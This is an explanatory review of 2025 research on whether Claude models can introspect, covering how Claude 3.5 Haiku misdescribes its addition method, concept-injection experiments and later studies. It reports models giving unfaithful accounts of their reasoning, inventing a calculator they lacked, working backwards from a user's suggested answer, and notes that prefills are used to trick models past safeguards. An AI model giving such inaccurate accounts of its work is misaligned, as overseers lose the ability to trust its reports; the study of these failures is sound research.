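# What Anthropic's 2025 introspection research found about how far models know themselves

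## Why is it not enough to ask a model how it works?

Introspection in a language model would be the ability to report correctly on what happens inside the model as it works. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two studies relevant to whether its models can do this. In March, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how one Claude model adds two numbers and found that the model's account of its method was wrong. In October, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) reported experiments that planted known concepts in the internal workings of several Claude models. Under the best conditions, the strongest model noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

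People already use models' explanations of themselves to debug model behaviour and to decide whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones, as Eftekharizadeh (2026) notes in *What Would Falsify It?*. Those uses make sense only if the explanation is somehow connected to whatever produced the answer.

### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads text in small pieces, called tokens, and computes which token should come next. It does this in a series of stages, called layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Each token has its own list of these numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The list after the last layer determines the next token. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. To write a longer reply, the model repeats the forward pass, each time with its latest token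 added to the text. So when a model explains an answer it has given, it produces the explanation in later passes than the answer.

Researchers can learn little from the raw numbers, because a single unit of the network usually responds to several unrelated things. They look instead for features, which are patterns in the activations that represent something recognisable, such as Texas or "the sum ends in 5".

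Developers train such a network in two phases. It first learns to predict a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and refers to itself as "I".

A model can sound introspective without being so because it learned from human writing, which is full of people describing their own thoughts. Lindsey points out that this writing gives a model a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent, whether or not it is one. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that the first phase of training does almost nothing to teach a network introspection, because the network is predicting other authors' words and knowledge of its own activations would hardly help. If a forum post breaks off just after its author begins a sentence about examining their own visual perception, the most likely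 continuation depends on what people tend to report about seeing, not on the state of the network.

That is little more than a reason for suspicion. According to the essay itself, a network might benefit from registering odd combinations of concepts in its own processing, and post-training on maths and code, where the network learns from its own attempts, might conceivably reward some self-monitoring. Still, that suspicion is enough to make a fluent self-description weak evidence. To check one, somebody has to find out independently what happened inside the network, as the March study did for a piece of arithmetic.

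### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model Anthropic released in October 2024. Their main tool was the attribution graph, a partial diagram of how features led to other features and finally to the output on a single prompt. They first trained a substitute for part of the network that replaced its hard-to-read units with 30 million features. Then, for each prompt, they traced the output back to the features that contributed to it, discarded the minor ones, and grouped similar features by hand.

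The substitute only approximates the real model, so a graph is a hypothesis. The team tested these hypotheses by altering features in the real model. For example, the graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas showed "Texas" features leading to "Austin". When the team suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

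For addition, the team ran 10,000 prompts through the model, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted on a grid where each feature was active. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" appears as evenly spaced diagonal lines. The graph of the model's computation for 36+59 showed two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding "something near 57" feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds another for "the sum is near 92". The other path works out only the last digit, but does so exactly. Features for a number ending in 9 feed a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds another for "the sum ends in 5". The team calls the middle step a lookup table because the model has in effect memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have. Neither path is enough to determine the answer alone, but they combine at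 the output to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Schoolchildren learn a different method. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1, so the tens digit depends on the sum of the ones column. In the team's graph, the tens digit comes from the rough estimate, and no step carries a 1.

There is good evidence that the model uses the lookup feature to add. The team found the feature active in texts that contain no explicit sum, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the model can get the volume's publication year by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead, which has the same last digit as 9 plus 9.

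The team then asked the model in a chat what 36+59 is, and it answered 95. When asked briefly how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. This correctly describes the method taught in school, but it doesn't match the graph. To check whether the chat question had triggered a different method from the bare sum, the team also traced the 95 in the chat version and found the same set of input, lookup and sum features.

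Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. Its training text contains people's explanations of addition, and it learned to imitate them by predicting that text. It learned to add separately, as training repeatedly adjusted its internal numbers towards right answers, and this produced the two parallel paths. Neither process required the model's explanations to draw on the mechanism it uses to add. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), is slightly more tentative, presenting this only as what the result "may reflect".

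This caution seems right, because the chat graph starts from the "95", not from the words of the explanation. The team observed how the answer arose but inferred where the explanation came from. They don't consider the failure inevitable, since a model trained on correct descriptions of its own internals might learn to give them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests this idea.

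### How strong is the addition result?

This evidence comes from one sum, one model and one reply. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs and estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter. The addition case doesn't show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribes its other skills in the same way.

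The graph is also incomplete, and the part it misses could include a carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. Dalton trained simple classifiers on the activations of Olmo-3-7B, a model whose internal numbers are public, and they could detect whether a given column of a sum had a carry coming in. But when Dalton tried to steer the model by swapping activations within 64 pairs of problems to flip a carry, one method produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of pairs, and another never did.

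A network can contain information about carries without anyone having shown that it uses that information. Claude 3.5 Haiku may represent a carry somewhere, but the route the researchers could trace to 95 did not run through one. The model's account was therefore at best badly incomplete, since it left out the rough estimate altogether.

Another worry is that the question "How did you get that?" is ambiguous. It can be a request for the actual process or for a demonstration that the answer is right. The model's reply is correct as a justification, since column addition does give 95. A person who had done the sum by rounding might well recite column addition to a child who asked. But the reply was in the first person and the past tense, so taken literally it is a false report. A better test would have used several wordings, including one that explicitly requested the internal process and allowed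 "I don't know" as an answer.

The same study also contains a case in which the written account was right. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, the graph contained the step the model wrote down, which was to take the square root of 64. The result of that step stayed at 8 whatever answer the user suggested. The model cannot directly compute the cosine of 23423, however. In one run it wrote that it had used a calculator it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation (though the team could not exclude one that its method missed). In another run the user suggested an answer of 4. The model was about to multiply an intermediate result by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and gave that result as 0.8. When the team changed the suggested answer, the steps changed to match it.

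The model wrote these steps while working towards an answer, whereas it gave its account of 36+59 afterwards, so the cases are not strictly parallel. The steps still make it harder to argue that a model's accounts of its work are always invented. But sound and fabricated working look equally orderly to a reader.

### Later tests of the same gap

Several groups have found that other language models also add by methods different from those taught in school. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers are public), on 10,000 sums. It found individual units that signal each of the ten possible last digits, and noisier units for the tens digit that may actually track the approximate size of the sum. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that a wide range of models have separate groups of units for different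 digit positions, and that intervening on one group selectively changed the digit at its position. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes three mid-sized models that represent numbers along a helix and add by manipulating it, a procedure the paper calls the "Clock" algorithm.

This work is all on mechanism, so it supports only half of the March finding. Testing the other half also requires asking the model how it adds. As of December 2026, no study seems to have done both with a newer Claude model.

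*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* is the closest follow-up on self-reports. The researchers trained new skills into two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, instead of tracing an existing skill, so they knew in advance what rule the model had to follow. One task was an invented board game on a four-by-four grid, in which a piece may capture only when it moves from certain "hot" squares. The models learned to choose good moves in a single forward pass, with no written reasoning. When the researchers asked for the rules or the reason behind a move, the models made up wrong answers. The results were much the same for chess puzzles.

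Sorting numbers into increasing order was a partial exception, since both models could usually state the rule. The researchers doubt that even this reflects self-knowledge, because increasing order is the obvious guess. In another task, the model had to look up two numbers in a table and add them. The trained model often described this rule correctly, but it had guessed the same rule about as often before any training.

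The models in these experiments were small, and their narrow training impaired them. After long training on chess, they had trouble saying anything coherent about chess. Their apparent lack of self-knowledge may partly be a general loss of the ability to explain.

Eftekharizadeh avoids that problem by leaving the models unchanged and adding a cause to the prompt. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. With this sentence, three open-weight models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models, in a separate turn, why they had chosen it. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations credited the expert; in the fourth, 6.4% did.

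The computation that produces an explanation might use the cue without naming it, and a transcript would look the same either way. Eftekharizadeh therefore does not conclude that the explanation is unconnected to the real cause. Three attempts to settle the question from the activations produced promising numbers in the three main models, but none of these results held up under a stricter control. A fourth model passed on one measure, but a flaw in the comparison makes the meaning of that result unclear. Whether explanations have access to the cause is therefore "not established". The same is true of 36+59, where the model's account was wrong, but nobody has shown that it lacked access to the information it needed.

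### What would count as introspection

If a wrong account does not prove that a model lacks access to its own workings, a right one does not prove that it has it either, as the lucky guesses in the table task showed. For his October study Lindsey therefore set four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet before it demonstrates what he calls introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the description is true. A model that claims to know something it does not know fails here.
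- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) only because training taught it to say so fails here.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the network, without a detour through the model's own earlier output. A model that works out that a user has tricked it past its safeguards by reading its own strange replies fails here.
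- Metacognitive representation: the report derives from an internal representation of the state, over and above the state itself. If researchers stimulate units that push a model towards the word "love", and it completes the stock phrase "I am thinking about" with "love", it fails here, because it registered nothing about its own state before the word came out.

The reply about addition fails the accuracy condition, and Lindsey lists models' descriptions of their own calculations among the known failures of accuracy. But he does not treat introspective awareness as all or nothing, and a model could meet the conditions for one kind of state while failing them for another. To test grounding, he used concept injection, which means adding the pattern for a known concept to the model's activations and checking whether its report changes. He had no direct test for metacognitive representation and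 relied on indirect evidence. Later papers have adopted his list of conditions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), for example, uses it to determine which reports count as introspective.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) roughly require only that a model's self-report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. By this standard, a model introspects if it writes a sentence and correctly judges from it whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reran that experiment on four models in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the setting. They also judged their own temperature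 no better than they judged other models'.

Song and colleagues propose a rival definition, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states through a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. By this definition, a patient who discovers a fever by reading a thermometer is not introspecting, because anyone in the room could read it equally well.

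## How often does a model notice a concept planted in its activations?

Lindsey finds Song and colleagues' definition more compelling than the looser one, and his main experiment reflects that. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he injects a known concept into the model's activations and asks the model whether it detects anything. He counts a success only if the model reports the injection before its own words could have revealed the concept, when an outsider reading the transcript would still have no evidence of it.

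### Making a concept vector and adding it

To plant the concept of bread, Lindsey first needs the pattern that represents it. He gives the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. At that point the model has read the request and is about to talk about bread. Much of the pattern has nothing to do with bread, though, because any request of this form would produce it. So he records the activations for 100 other words in the same sentence, such as "desks", "laughter" and "glaciers", and subtracts their average. The remainder is the concept vector:

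$$v_c = a_c - \bar{a}$$

Here $a_c$ is the list of numbers for the concept and $\bar{a}$ is the average list for the 100 baseline words. To inject the concept, he multiplies the vector by a chosen number, the injection strength $\alpha$, and adds the result to the residual stream $h$ at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

Suppose each token were represented by two numbers instead of thousands. If "bread" gave (3, 1) and the average word gave (1, 1), the vector for bread would be the difference, (2, 0). Injecting it at strength 2 would turn a residual stream of (0, 5) into (4, 5). *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) describes the procedure the same way for its replication on two large open-weight models.

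Lindsey made 50 such vectors from a randomly selected list of words, including "dust", "trumpets", "secrecy", "volcanoes" and "algorithms". As a check that a vector represents its word, he notes that adding it strongly enough pulls the model's replies towards that word. He lists as a limitation that a vector may also carry other meanings.

The paper's most striking examples use a different method, subtracting the activations for one text from those for a closely matched text. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* describes the two sentences used for the "betrayal" vector. In one, a person keeps a friend's secret, and in the other he doesn't. Lindsey says he cherry-picked these examples, but the success rates come from the 50 words.

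### The question and the marking rule

The prompt opens with a message from an interpretability researcher, someone who studies the internals of neural networks. The researcher says they can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, and that they will do so on 50% of trials and use the rest as controls. The model's reply, "Ok.", is written in advance. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

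On injection trials, Lindsey starts adding the vector at the line break just before the question and continues until the end of the reply. The injection therefore doesn't affect how the model processes the explanation, but the concept stays in its activations throughout the answer.

He repeated this at evenly spaced layers and at strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. Each trial used a random concept from the list, and he cut replies off at 100 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies.

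To pass, a reply had to be coherent, answer yes, and name the concept or something closely related. It also had to report the detection before naming the concept, or at the same time. A reply that began with the concept word failed automatically. In another failed reply, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then remarked that this was odd and correctly named the injected thought. By then it could have read the answer in its own text.

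Two details of the grading affect the scores. A reply that denies having thoughts at all fails the coherence check, which lowers the scores of models whose post-training taught them to issue such denials. The instructions are also lenient in accepting "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the word, which is very close to "I am thinking about love", Lindsey's own example of a reply that should not count. This leniency would matter if many of the passing replies were worded this way, but the successful replies he prints mostly open with an explicit "I do detect" or "I notice something".

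### About one trial in five

Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 passed on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at their best layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, no production model (one Anthropic released to customers) claimed to detect a thought. Nobody had trained the models for the task, which Lindsey told Transformer was the interesting thing about the result.

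For Opus 4.1, success peaked sharply at one layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Other models also tended to peak in the second half, though not always as sharply. Since Lindsey computed each vector at the layer where he injected it, the peak could reflect where the model represents concepts most clearly, how the later layers process them, or both. When he injected a vector after the peak layer, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising that it had been injected.

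Strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. At low strengths the model usually reported nothing, perhaps because the signal was too weak to notice. But it also missed some concepts at strengths where it noticed others, which looks more like a failure of introspection.

Some denials still showed the concept's influence. With "ocean" injected, the model once said it detected nothing, then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". At high strengths, the concept dominated the model's replies. Injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and injecting "dust" produced a report of a faint speck of dust, as if the model could see one. Stronger injections often produced garbled text. The injection strength must therefore fall within a narrow range, strong enough for the model to notice the concept but weak enough for it to answer the question.

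The 20% figure is a rough estimate. With 50 trials, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 50}$, or about 5.7 percentage points, so a 95% range runs from roughly 9% to 31%. It is also the best result from a search over layers and strengths, and the best of several noisy results tends to exceed its true rate. If five settings all had a true success rate of 15%, the highest observed rate would typically be around 20%.

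But I doubt luck explains the whole effect, because the model had to produce the right word with no list to choose from. Lindsey also ran tests with the layer and strength already fixed, and the model still succeeded on some trials with new words. The main uncertainty is how large the effect is.

### Which concepts, and which models?

In those further tests, Lindsey used 50 words from each of five categories: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", but had some success in every category. The main list consists mostly of physical things, so a list of abstract nouns would probably have produced a higher headline rate.

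He also injected random vectors, which represent nothing in particular. The model detected none of these until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it reported an injected thought in only 9 of 100 trials. These nine replies met a lower standard than those counted in the 20%, because a random vector has no concept for the model to name. Much smaller concept vectors did better on the harder test, so detection evidently depends on more than a vector's size.

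At strength 4, injecting a concept vector with its sign reversed was about as effective as injecting the original. The words the model offered for random and reversed vectors, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made these words up, though it may really have detected that something was there.

Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best and were also the most capable of the nine production models Lindsey tested. Among the other seven, performance did not strongly track capability, and Lindsey told Transformer that "there's not a clear trend line". The evidence that introspection improves with capability therefore depends heavily on two closely related models. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate what made these two better.

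Post-training affects the results. Lindsey tested "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some often claimed to detect thoughts when he had injected none, but the helpful-only variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 scored well above their false-positive rates. Some older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, so their low scores may understate what they can do.

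Base models, which have had no post-training, generally produced many false positives. None had any net success, which Lindsey measures as the rate of correct identifications minus the rate of false positives. This measure is harsh on a model that often claims detections, because a true positive requires the right concept, while any claimed detection in a control trial counts as a false positive. But a fairer comparison, of how often a model claims a detection with and without an injection, gives a similar result. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, claimed a detection in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so it was not telling the two apart.

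### Could the vector simply make the model say yes?

Injecting a concept vector might make the model more likely to say yes to any question it would normally answer no, either by biasing it towards agreement or by making it less sure of itself. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions of Opus 4.1, all with the correct answer no. Half were factual, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. The injections did not increase the rate of yes answers. The replies became incoherent at high strengths, but not at strength 2, which he used for the main results.

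This rules out a general bias towards answering yes. It is weaker evidence against a bias that appears only when the model is unsure, because the model presumably has little doubt that humans can't breathe underwater. Lederman and Mahowald later used questions that more closely resembled the injection prompt, and found a bias towards yes at many layers of the models they tested.

Another possibility is that the vector makes the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread is the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore changed the end of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then talk about bread just as easily after answering "no". If this tendency were producing the "yes" answers, many of them should have disappeared.

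Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in nine of 50 trials (18%). With so few trials, the test could have missed a moderate drop in detection, but probably not a collapse. The two open-weight models tested in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also still detected injections at moderate rates under the same variant, with no false positives.

### The 42% that is not a success rate

Lindsey also asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time without an injected concept and 42% of the time with one, again out of 50 trials. Some coverage took this to mean that an easier question had doubled the model's accuracy. For example, Gülen (2025) reported in *Anthropic study reveals AIs can’t reliably explain their own thoughts* that the "success rate rose to 42 percent".

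In this comparison, the model said yes 20% of the time with no injection. That is a false-alarm rate, and it matches the success rate in the main experiment only by coincidence. The 42% counts every yes, even when the reply had nothing to do with the concept. Only 2 of the 50 replies suggested introspective awareness. With "amphitheaters" injected, the model described concert halls "made of pure cognitive structure", and with "memories" it mentioned "different textures of remembering".

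The model's success rate fell from about 20% to 4% without the original prompt's explanation of what to look for. Lindsey concludes that this explanation makes the model better at detecting injections.

He also asked the models what they were thinking about or what was going on in their minds. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept significantly more often than the other models. He considers these successes less impressive because an impulse to say the word would be enough to produce that answer.

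### What are a "yes" and a "no" worth?

Imagine 1,000 trials of the main experiment, half of them with an injection. With a 20% detection rate and no false alarms, the model says yes in 100 of the 500 injection trials and no in the other 400. It also says no in all 500 control trials. Every yes therefore follows an injection, while 400 of the 900 noes do too:

$$P(\text{injection} \mid \text{no}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

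Before the model answers, the chance that a concept was injected is 50%. That chance rises to nearly 100% if the model says it notices one but falls only to 44% if it says it doesn't, so a denial is very weak evidence that no concept was injected.

The calculation counts every failed injection trial as a no, although in some of them the model may have said yes but named the wrong concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* avoids this problem by counting how often the model detects an injection separately from how often it also names the concept correctly. If the model said yes in half the injection trials, whether or not it named the right concept, the chance that a concept had been injected when the model said no would fall to a third.

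A yes is only "nearly" conclusive because 100 control trials without a false alarm can't rule out false alarms. If the true rate were 3%, 100 trials would still produce none about 5% of the time. At that rate, a yes in this experiment, where half the trials are injections, would mean an 87% chance of an injection. If only one trial in 100 were an injection, the chance would be about 6%, because false alarms would greatly outnumber real detections.

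For anyone using self-reports to catch rare problems inside a model, a very low false-alarm rate may therefore matter more than a high detection rate. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) gives a tighter estimate for a different model. With a somewhat different prompt, Gemma-3-27B detected and named the concept in 34.7% of injection trials and raised 3 false alarms in 972 control trials. At those rates, a yes would be correct slightly more than half the time, even if only one trial in 100 had an injection.

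The "anything unusual" question is a much worse test for injections. If half the trials had injections, a yes would raise the probability of an injection from 50% to only 68%, and a no would lower it to 42%.

### Which parts of a reply does the experiment check?

When Lindsey injected the concept "constellations", Opus 4.1 replied that it detected a thought about constellations, "specifically Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in my processing". It added that the thought felt artificially placed. Lindsey can verify the detection and the concept's name because he knows what he injected, but he has no independent record of whether anything was vivid or felt artificial.

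These descriptions may be embellishments, and he thinks the prompt's mention of injected thoughts probably encourages them. The same applies to the emotions Opus 4.1 claimed to feel when he injected vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation". It also applies to the phrase in Transformer's headline, which comes from a reply describing "something that feels like an intrusive thought" about betrayal. The experiment supports the model's claim to have noticed the concept of betrayal, but not its claim that the thought felt intrusive.

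Researchers could test some of these claims. If a model calls an injected thought "overly intense", they could vary the injection strength and see whether its descriptions of intensity change to match. A claim that the thought is unrelated to the conversation is true, but the model could work that out by reading the conversation.

Of the two verified parts, noticing the injection is more impressive than naming the concept. A model with a bread vector in its activations tends to talk about bread whether or not it has noticed anything, so Lindsey doesn't find it surprising that the model can name the concept once it has reported an injection. It is harder to explain how the model notices the injection, because it must somehow register that the concept doesn't fit the context.

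## What else could the models report or control, and what did Lindsey conclude?

When a model reports an injected concept, it might be misreading its prompt rather than noticing an odd internal state. Lindsey makes concept vectors from the activations that text produces in a model, so injecting "bread" might have much the same effect as writing "bread" into the prompt. The model would then be reporting a hallucinated word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests for this in its second experiment. Two further experiments test whether a model can tell its own words from words inserted into its response, and whether it can change its activations on request.

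### Telling a thought from a text

Lindsey gave the model an ordinary sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and injected an unrelated concept only on that sentence's tokens. He asked the model either to say what word it thinks about when it reads the sentence or to repeat the sentence, and in both cases told it to "Answer immediately."

Lindsey used 50 random pairings of sentence and concept. A copy counted as correct only if it contained the sentence word for word. To grade the reported thought, Claude Sonnet 4 read the model's answer and picked the most related word from a list of ten, one of which was the injected concept. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

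Opus 4.1 could do both tasks at intermediate injection strengths and within a certain range of layers. Its best layer was the same as in the main experiment, about two thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey scored each model by the share of pairings for which it got both answers right. Opus 4 and 4.1 scored highest, but every model scored well above chance.

This is good evidence that the injected concept doesn't simply overwrite the text. But the task is easier than the main experiment, because the question presupposes that the model is thinking of a word, so an impulse to say "bread" is enough to pass. The grading is also loose, since "toast" would presumably count.

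The result also depends on the prompt's wording. Lindsey reports that in informal trials, the Opus models did substantially worse without "Answer immediately". He doesn't explain why, but perhaps a less hurried answer draws more on the sentence itself, which is naturally associated with "time" but not "bread". He treats the result as proof that the ability exists in some setting and makes no claim about how general it is.

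Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising either, because models have to match instructions to the right machinery in almost every task, and this case is special only in that the instruction mentions thoughts. The machinery here is likely a set of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model may repeat the line using heads that read from early layers, which stay close to the literal words, and report the thought using heads that read from later, more abstract layers. Alternatively, the same layers may hold both kinds of information in separate directions.

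Lindsey asked for the thought and the text in separate runs. *Did I See It or Think It?* set a harder test for models that process images as well as text. Each model had to say in a single reply what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. Gemma-3-27B, the best of the six models, detected and named the concept in about a third of trials when the picture was blank grey, but in only 2.7% when it showed an unrelated object. Injecting the concept at a slightly earlier layer helped, but the model still got both the object and the thought right in only 9% of trials. Stronger injections made the results worse, and at twice the usual strength, the model listed the injected concept as something it could see in 51% of trials. These tests used Gemma rather than Claude, and pictures rather than sentences, but a model's ability to separate thoughts from input seems fragile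 when it has to report both together.

### Did the model mean to say "bread"?

Users can sometimes write the start of a language model's reply, as if the model had written it. This is called a prefill, and people often use it to trick models past their safeguards. Developers train models to resist the trick, so models have become fairly good at spotting words that are out of character for them.

In the third experiment, Lindsey again asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but he filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Models usually call it an accident, which is correct in that they didn't choose the word.

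A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" would be a strange response to it. Or it could draw on what it had computed before the word appeared, including its prediction of the next word, which is the nearest thing it has to an intention. To find out which, Lindsey injected the "bread" vector on the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. This left the text unchanged but made the activations resemble those of a model about to talk about bread.

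He describes this as injecting the concept "retroactively", which puzzled one reader in a discussion of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* on the forum LessWrong. The model processes the whole conversation before it answers, but it computes later tokens partly from the activations at earlier ones, so a change made at the sentence is still available when the model reaches the question about its intentions.

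Lindsey measured how often the model disowned the prefilled word across 50 pairs of sentences and words. When he injected the matching concept within a certain range of layers, Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often than when he injected nothing or a different concept. The mere presence of an injection therefore doesn't explain the change.

Even if the model did consult its earlier activations, it made up its reason for choosing the word in both examples Lindsey prints. It gave one explanation confidently. In the "bread" example, it backed away from its explanation as bizarre, though Lindsey still counts that reply as a claim of intention.

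Injecting the vector after the prefill, on the tokens of the question, did not have a similar effect. If the injection had merely made bread more prominent, or made the model more willing to agree, it should have worked there too. A check on intentions would compare the word with the activations that came before it, which an injection at the question comes too late to change. Lindsey suggests that "concordance heads", a type of attention head described in earlier Anthropic work, might make the comparison. Such a check would be useful in ordinary operation, because a measure of how predictable the text has been so far helps a model predict what comes next. It would also help an assistant detect prefills.

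The experiment's weakness is that it doesn't establish exactly what the model consults. Lindsey himself describes a spectrum running from the raw text to a late representation of the planned word. Injecting "bread" over a sentence could make the sentence seem related to bread, so the model could accept "bread" as a reasonable response without consulting any plan. Another LessWrong reader proposed roughly this explanation. Lindsey did check that the model could still copy the sentence, but a model can copy a sentence correctly even if the sentence has picked up new associations. Injecting at the question doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves the sentence untouched.

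Anthropic's post about the research, *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), is more definite. It states that the model "isn't just re-reading what it said and making a judgment" but refers back to what it had planned to say. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second.

Among the Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drops in how often they disowned words, and many others showed smaller drops. Each model's score is its largest drop at any layer and strength, measured against the lower of the control rates. Using the lower rate reduces the score, but picking the largest of many noisy results tends to inflate it, so some of the small drops could be chance.

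Injection worked best in Opus 4.1 at a layer slightly more than halfway through the network, and was not effective at the two-thirds layer that had worked best in the earlier experiments. The thought-versus-text experiment used the same concept vectors, injected them at the same place in the prompt and opened with the same request. If one mechanism handled both tasks, a layer that worked for one should have worked for the other. Lindsey concludes that the model uses different mechanisms to report its thoughts and to check its intentions.

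### Thinking about aquariums on request

In the fourth experiment, which involved no injection, Lindsey told the model to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the comparison condition, he told it not to think about the word. He told it to write nothing else in both conditions, so the visible output was the same.

He then measured how closely the activations $h$ on each token of the copied sentence pointed in the direction of the concept vector $v$, using cosine similarity:

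$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the earlier example, where the vector for bread was (2, 0), activations of (4, 3) would score 0.8 and (0, 5) would score 0. As a baseline, Lindsey computed the same measure for a set of unrelated words.

On average, every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to think about it, most models represented it above baseline. Anthropic's post compares this to the difficulty of not thinking about a polar bear when told not to. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) found the same pattern with a different way of reading activations. Models represented a forbidden concept less strongly than a requested one, but much more strongly than one nobody had mentioned.

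Incentives affected Opus 4.1 about as much as direct instructions did. Changing "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" to a threat of punishment made a similar difference to changing an instruction to think about aquariums into an instruction not to. The difference between "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" was much smaller or absent. The model was therefore responding to what the prompt asked of it, not just to a "don't" near the word.

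The models rank differently here. Opus 4 and 4.1 don't stand out, and the older, less capable models usually have a larger gap between the two conditions. The newer ones differ at the end of the network. In Opus 4.1, the representation of the word fades to baseline by the final layer, so it has practically no effect on what the model writes. In the Claude 3 models, it is still above baseline there, which Lindsey likens to a "motor impulse" to say the word. He adds that the newer models may be more confident about the next word of the sentence, which would drown out everything else in the last layers.

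None of this requires the model to know anything about its own state. Attention heads carry forward some information about every earlier word, which would explain why even a forbidden word stays above baseline. An instruction to think about aquariums could mark that word as worth more attention, probably through the same mechanism that lets a model follow an instruction to *talk* about aquariums. The model never has to check whether it is succeeding, and nobody asks it to report anything. Lindsey acknowledges this and includes the experiment only to give a fuller picture of related abilities. Anthropic goes further in its post, saying the gap suggests "a degree of deliberate control". "Control" is fair if it means that instructions change the activations, but the experiment cannot show that anything was deliberate.

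### One inner view or several narrow circuits?

Lindsey concludes that current models have some "functional introspective awareness", meaning they can sometimes report correctly on their internal states, whatever that means philosophically. He calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent", partly because the success rate in the main experiment was 20% and the results changed without the instruction "Answer immediately".

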